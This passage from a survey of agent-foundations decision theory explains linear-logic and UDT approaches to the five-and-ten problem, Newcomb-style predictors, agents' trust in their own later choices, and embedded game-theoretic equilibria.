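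In linear logic, by contrast, using a premise consumes it, as paying a dollar to a vending machine consumes the dollar. Taylor applied this to the five-and-ten problem by letting the agent turn "start" into either "end, with five dollars" or "end, with ten dollars". Both steps are available, but each uses up the start, so only one can happen. The agent looks for the plan that provably yields the most money and takes the ten. Facts about what its program returns become available only after it has acted. The agent can use these facts more than once, which matters in Newcomb's problem because the same output has to count in both the prediction and the choice.

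In the exchange with Leong, Taylor presents this mainly as a precise setting in which an agent has real options although a fixed program determines which one it takes, rather than as a cure for spurious proofs. If the agent somehow learned beforehand that its program returns "five", it could still derive that taking the ten yields any amount of money. It is protected because it acts on the highest amount it can guarantee, which would make it take the ten and refute what it had learned. Taylor regards this as essentially Benson-Tilsen's solution, so the decision rule, rather than the logic, again protects the agent.

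### Expected utility and trust in one's later choices

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) return to conditioning in a more ambitious form in *Understanding Trust*. They ask when an agent would be content to leave its later decisions as they are instead of modifying itself. Löb's theorem is an obstacle for logical agents, because they would have to prove that their successors' proofs are reliable. Stuart Armstrong had observed that the theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning, which suggested that agents that maximise expected utility might do better.

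The paper considers two versions of UDT, both due to Dai. Let p be the agent's prior beliefs, o an observation and π a policy, which assigns an action to each observation. UDT 1.0 chooses each action separately:

> after observing o, take the action a with the highest E(U | I do a after observing o)

UDT 1.1 chooses the whole policy at once:

> follow the policy π with the highest E(U | my policy is π)

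Both expectations use the prior p. UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 can choose differently in a game with a red and a green button. The agent presses a button, loses its memory, is told that this is its second try, and presses again. Pressing green twice pays $10, pressing red twice pays $5, and anything else pays nothing. UDT 1.1 presses green both times, but UDT 1.0 may press red if its prior makes it likely that it presses red on the other try.

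"I do a" is a sentence in the agent's own language. Demski and colleagues point out that it is neither a contradiction nor a tautology as long as the agent doesn't already know the details of its policy. This is their assumption about counterfactuals. If it holds, UDT takes the ten in the five-and-ten universe, and it takes one box in Newcomb's problem if its prior links the prediction to its action. If p assigns probability zero to taking the ten, the value of taking it is still undefined.

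Their simplest theorem is that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself if policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. They find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes everything in advance, leaving the agent no later decisions to trust. A similar theorem holds for UDT 1.0, assuming that whenever some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its individual actions also looks at least as good. This assumption rules out traps like the one with the buttons, but Demski and colleagues call it "bold and unjustifiable".

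Their main theorem has the agent reason about its later decision without predicting it. It needs five assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes only one response and can't force further modifications.
- Forcing a later response is worth exactly as much as only pretending to force it, given that the agent would respond that way anyway.
- If the agent knows only that its later response will be the one that belongs to the best pair of actions, it expects at least as much as it would from the best pair spelled out.
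- The agent is certain that the response that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair.
- The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0.

Under these assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. The assumption about pretending is a claim about counterfactuals, because it makes a forced response and a freely chosen one interchangeable. A universe that rewarded agents for binding themselves would violate it. Demski and colleagues worry more about the assumption concerning the best pair, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

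### Going back to a prior about mathematics

UDT judges policies by the beliefs it held before observing anything, so it has a good reason for not knowing its own action. But an agent with its own source code can learn its action by calculation alone, so its prior would have to date from before it did the mathematics. Garrabrant's other obstacle for logical inductors shows why one would want such a prior. The agent knows a bit b that a powerful predictor doesn't know, and takes either 5 or 10. The agent gets a large reward if b is 1 and the predictor expects that it would take the 5 were b 0.

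The best policy is to take the 10 if b is 1 and the 5 if b is 0. An agent that acts on what it knows takes the 10 in both cases. If b is 0, no reward is at stake, and if b is 1, the agent can't change what it would have done if b were 0. Garrabrant compares this to keeping a secret, which is easier for people who behave the same way when they have nothing to hide. Choosing a policy using an even prior over b would solve the problem. But a logical inductor has no sensible prior to go back to, because its beliefs before it has done much computation can be almost anything.

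Demski and colleagues therefore want an agent that uses what it has worked out unless it has a good reason not to. They model this with a bet on a biased coin, offered by a perfect predictor. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, provided the agent would have paid on heads. The agent doesn't know the bias but sees some practice flips first. Whether it should use them depends on how the predictor decides what the agent would have done. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after these same practice flips, the agent should estimate the bias from them and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay.

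If we carry this over to mathematics, the agent's "observation" becomes its entire state of belief, and a sentence describing that state is longer than any the market currently prices. Eisenstat proposed extra rules for pricing such long sentences, so that each change in the market counts as an ordinary Bayesian update. The rules still permit absurd beliefs, such as certainty that prices will never change. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions would make UDT 1.0 work here, including sensible beliefs about sentences of the form "I do a", but they have not proved this.

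*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes the counterfactuals as given rather than deriving them. Classical game theory assumes that if one player changes policy, the others' policies stay the same. The paper replaces this assumption with an explicit description, which all players accept in advance, of how their policies may depend on each other. A set of policies is an "embedded equilibrium" if, according to that description, no player would do better by changing policy. Mutual cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma can be such an equilibrium, but if the players agreed that their policies were independent, each would do better by defecting.
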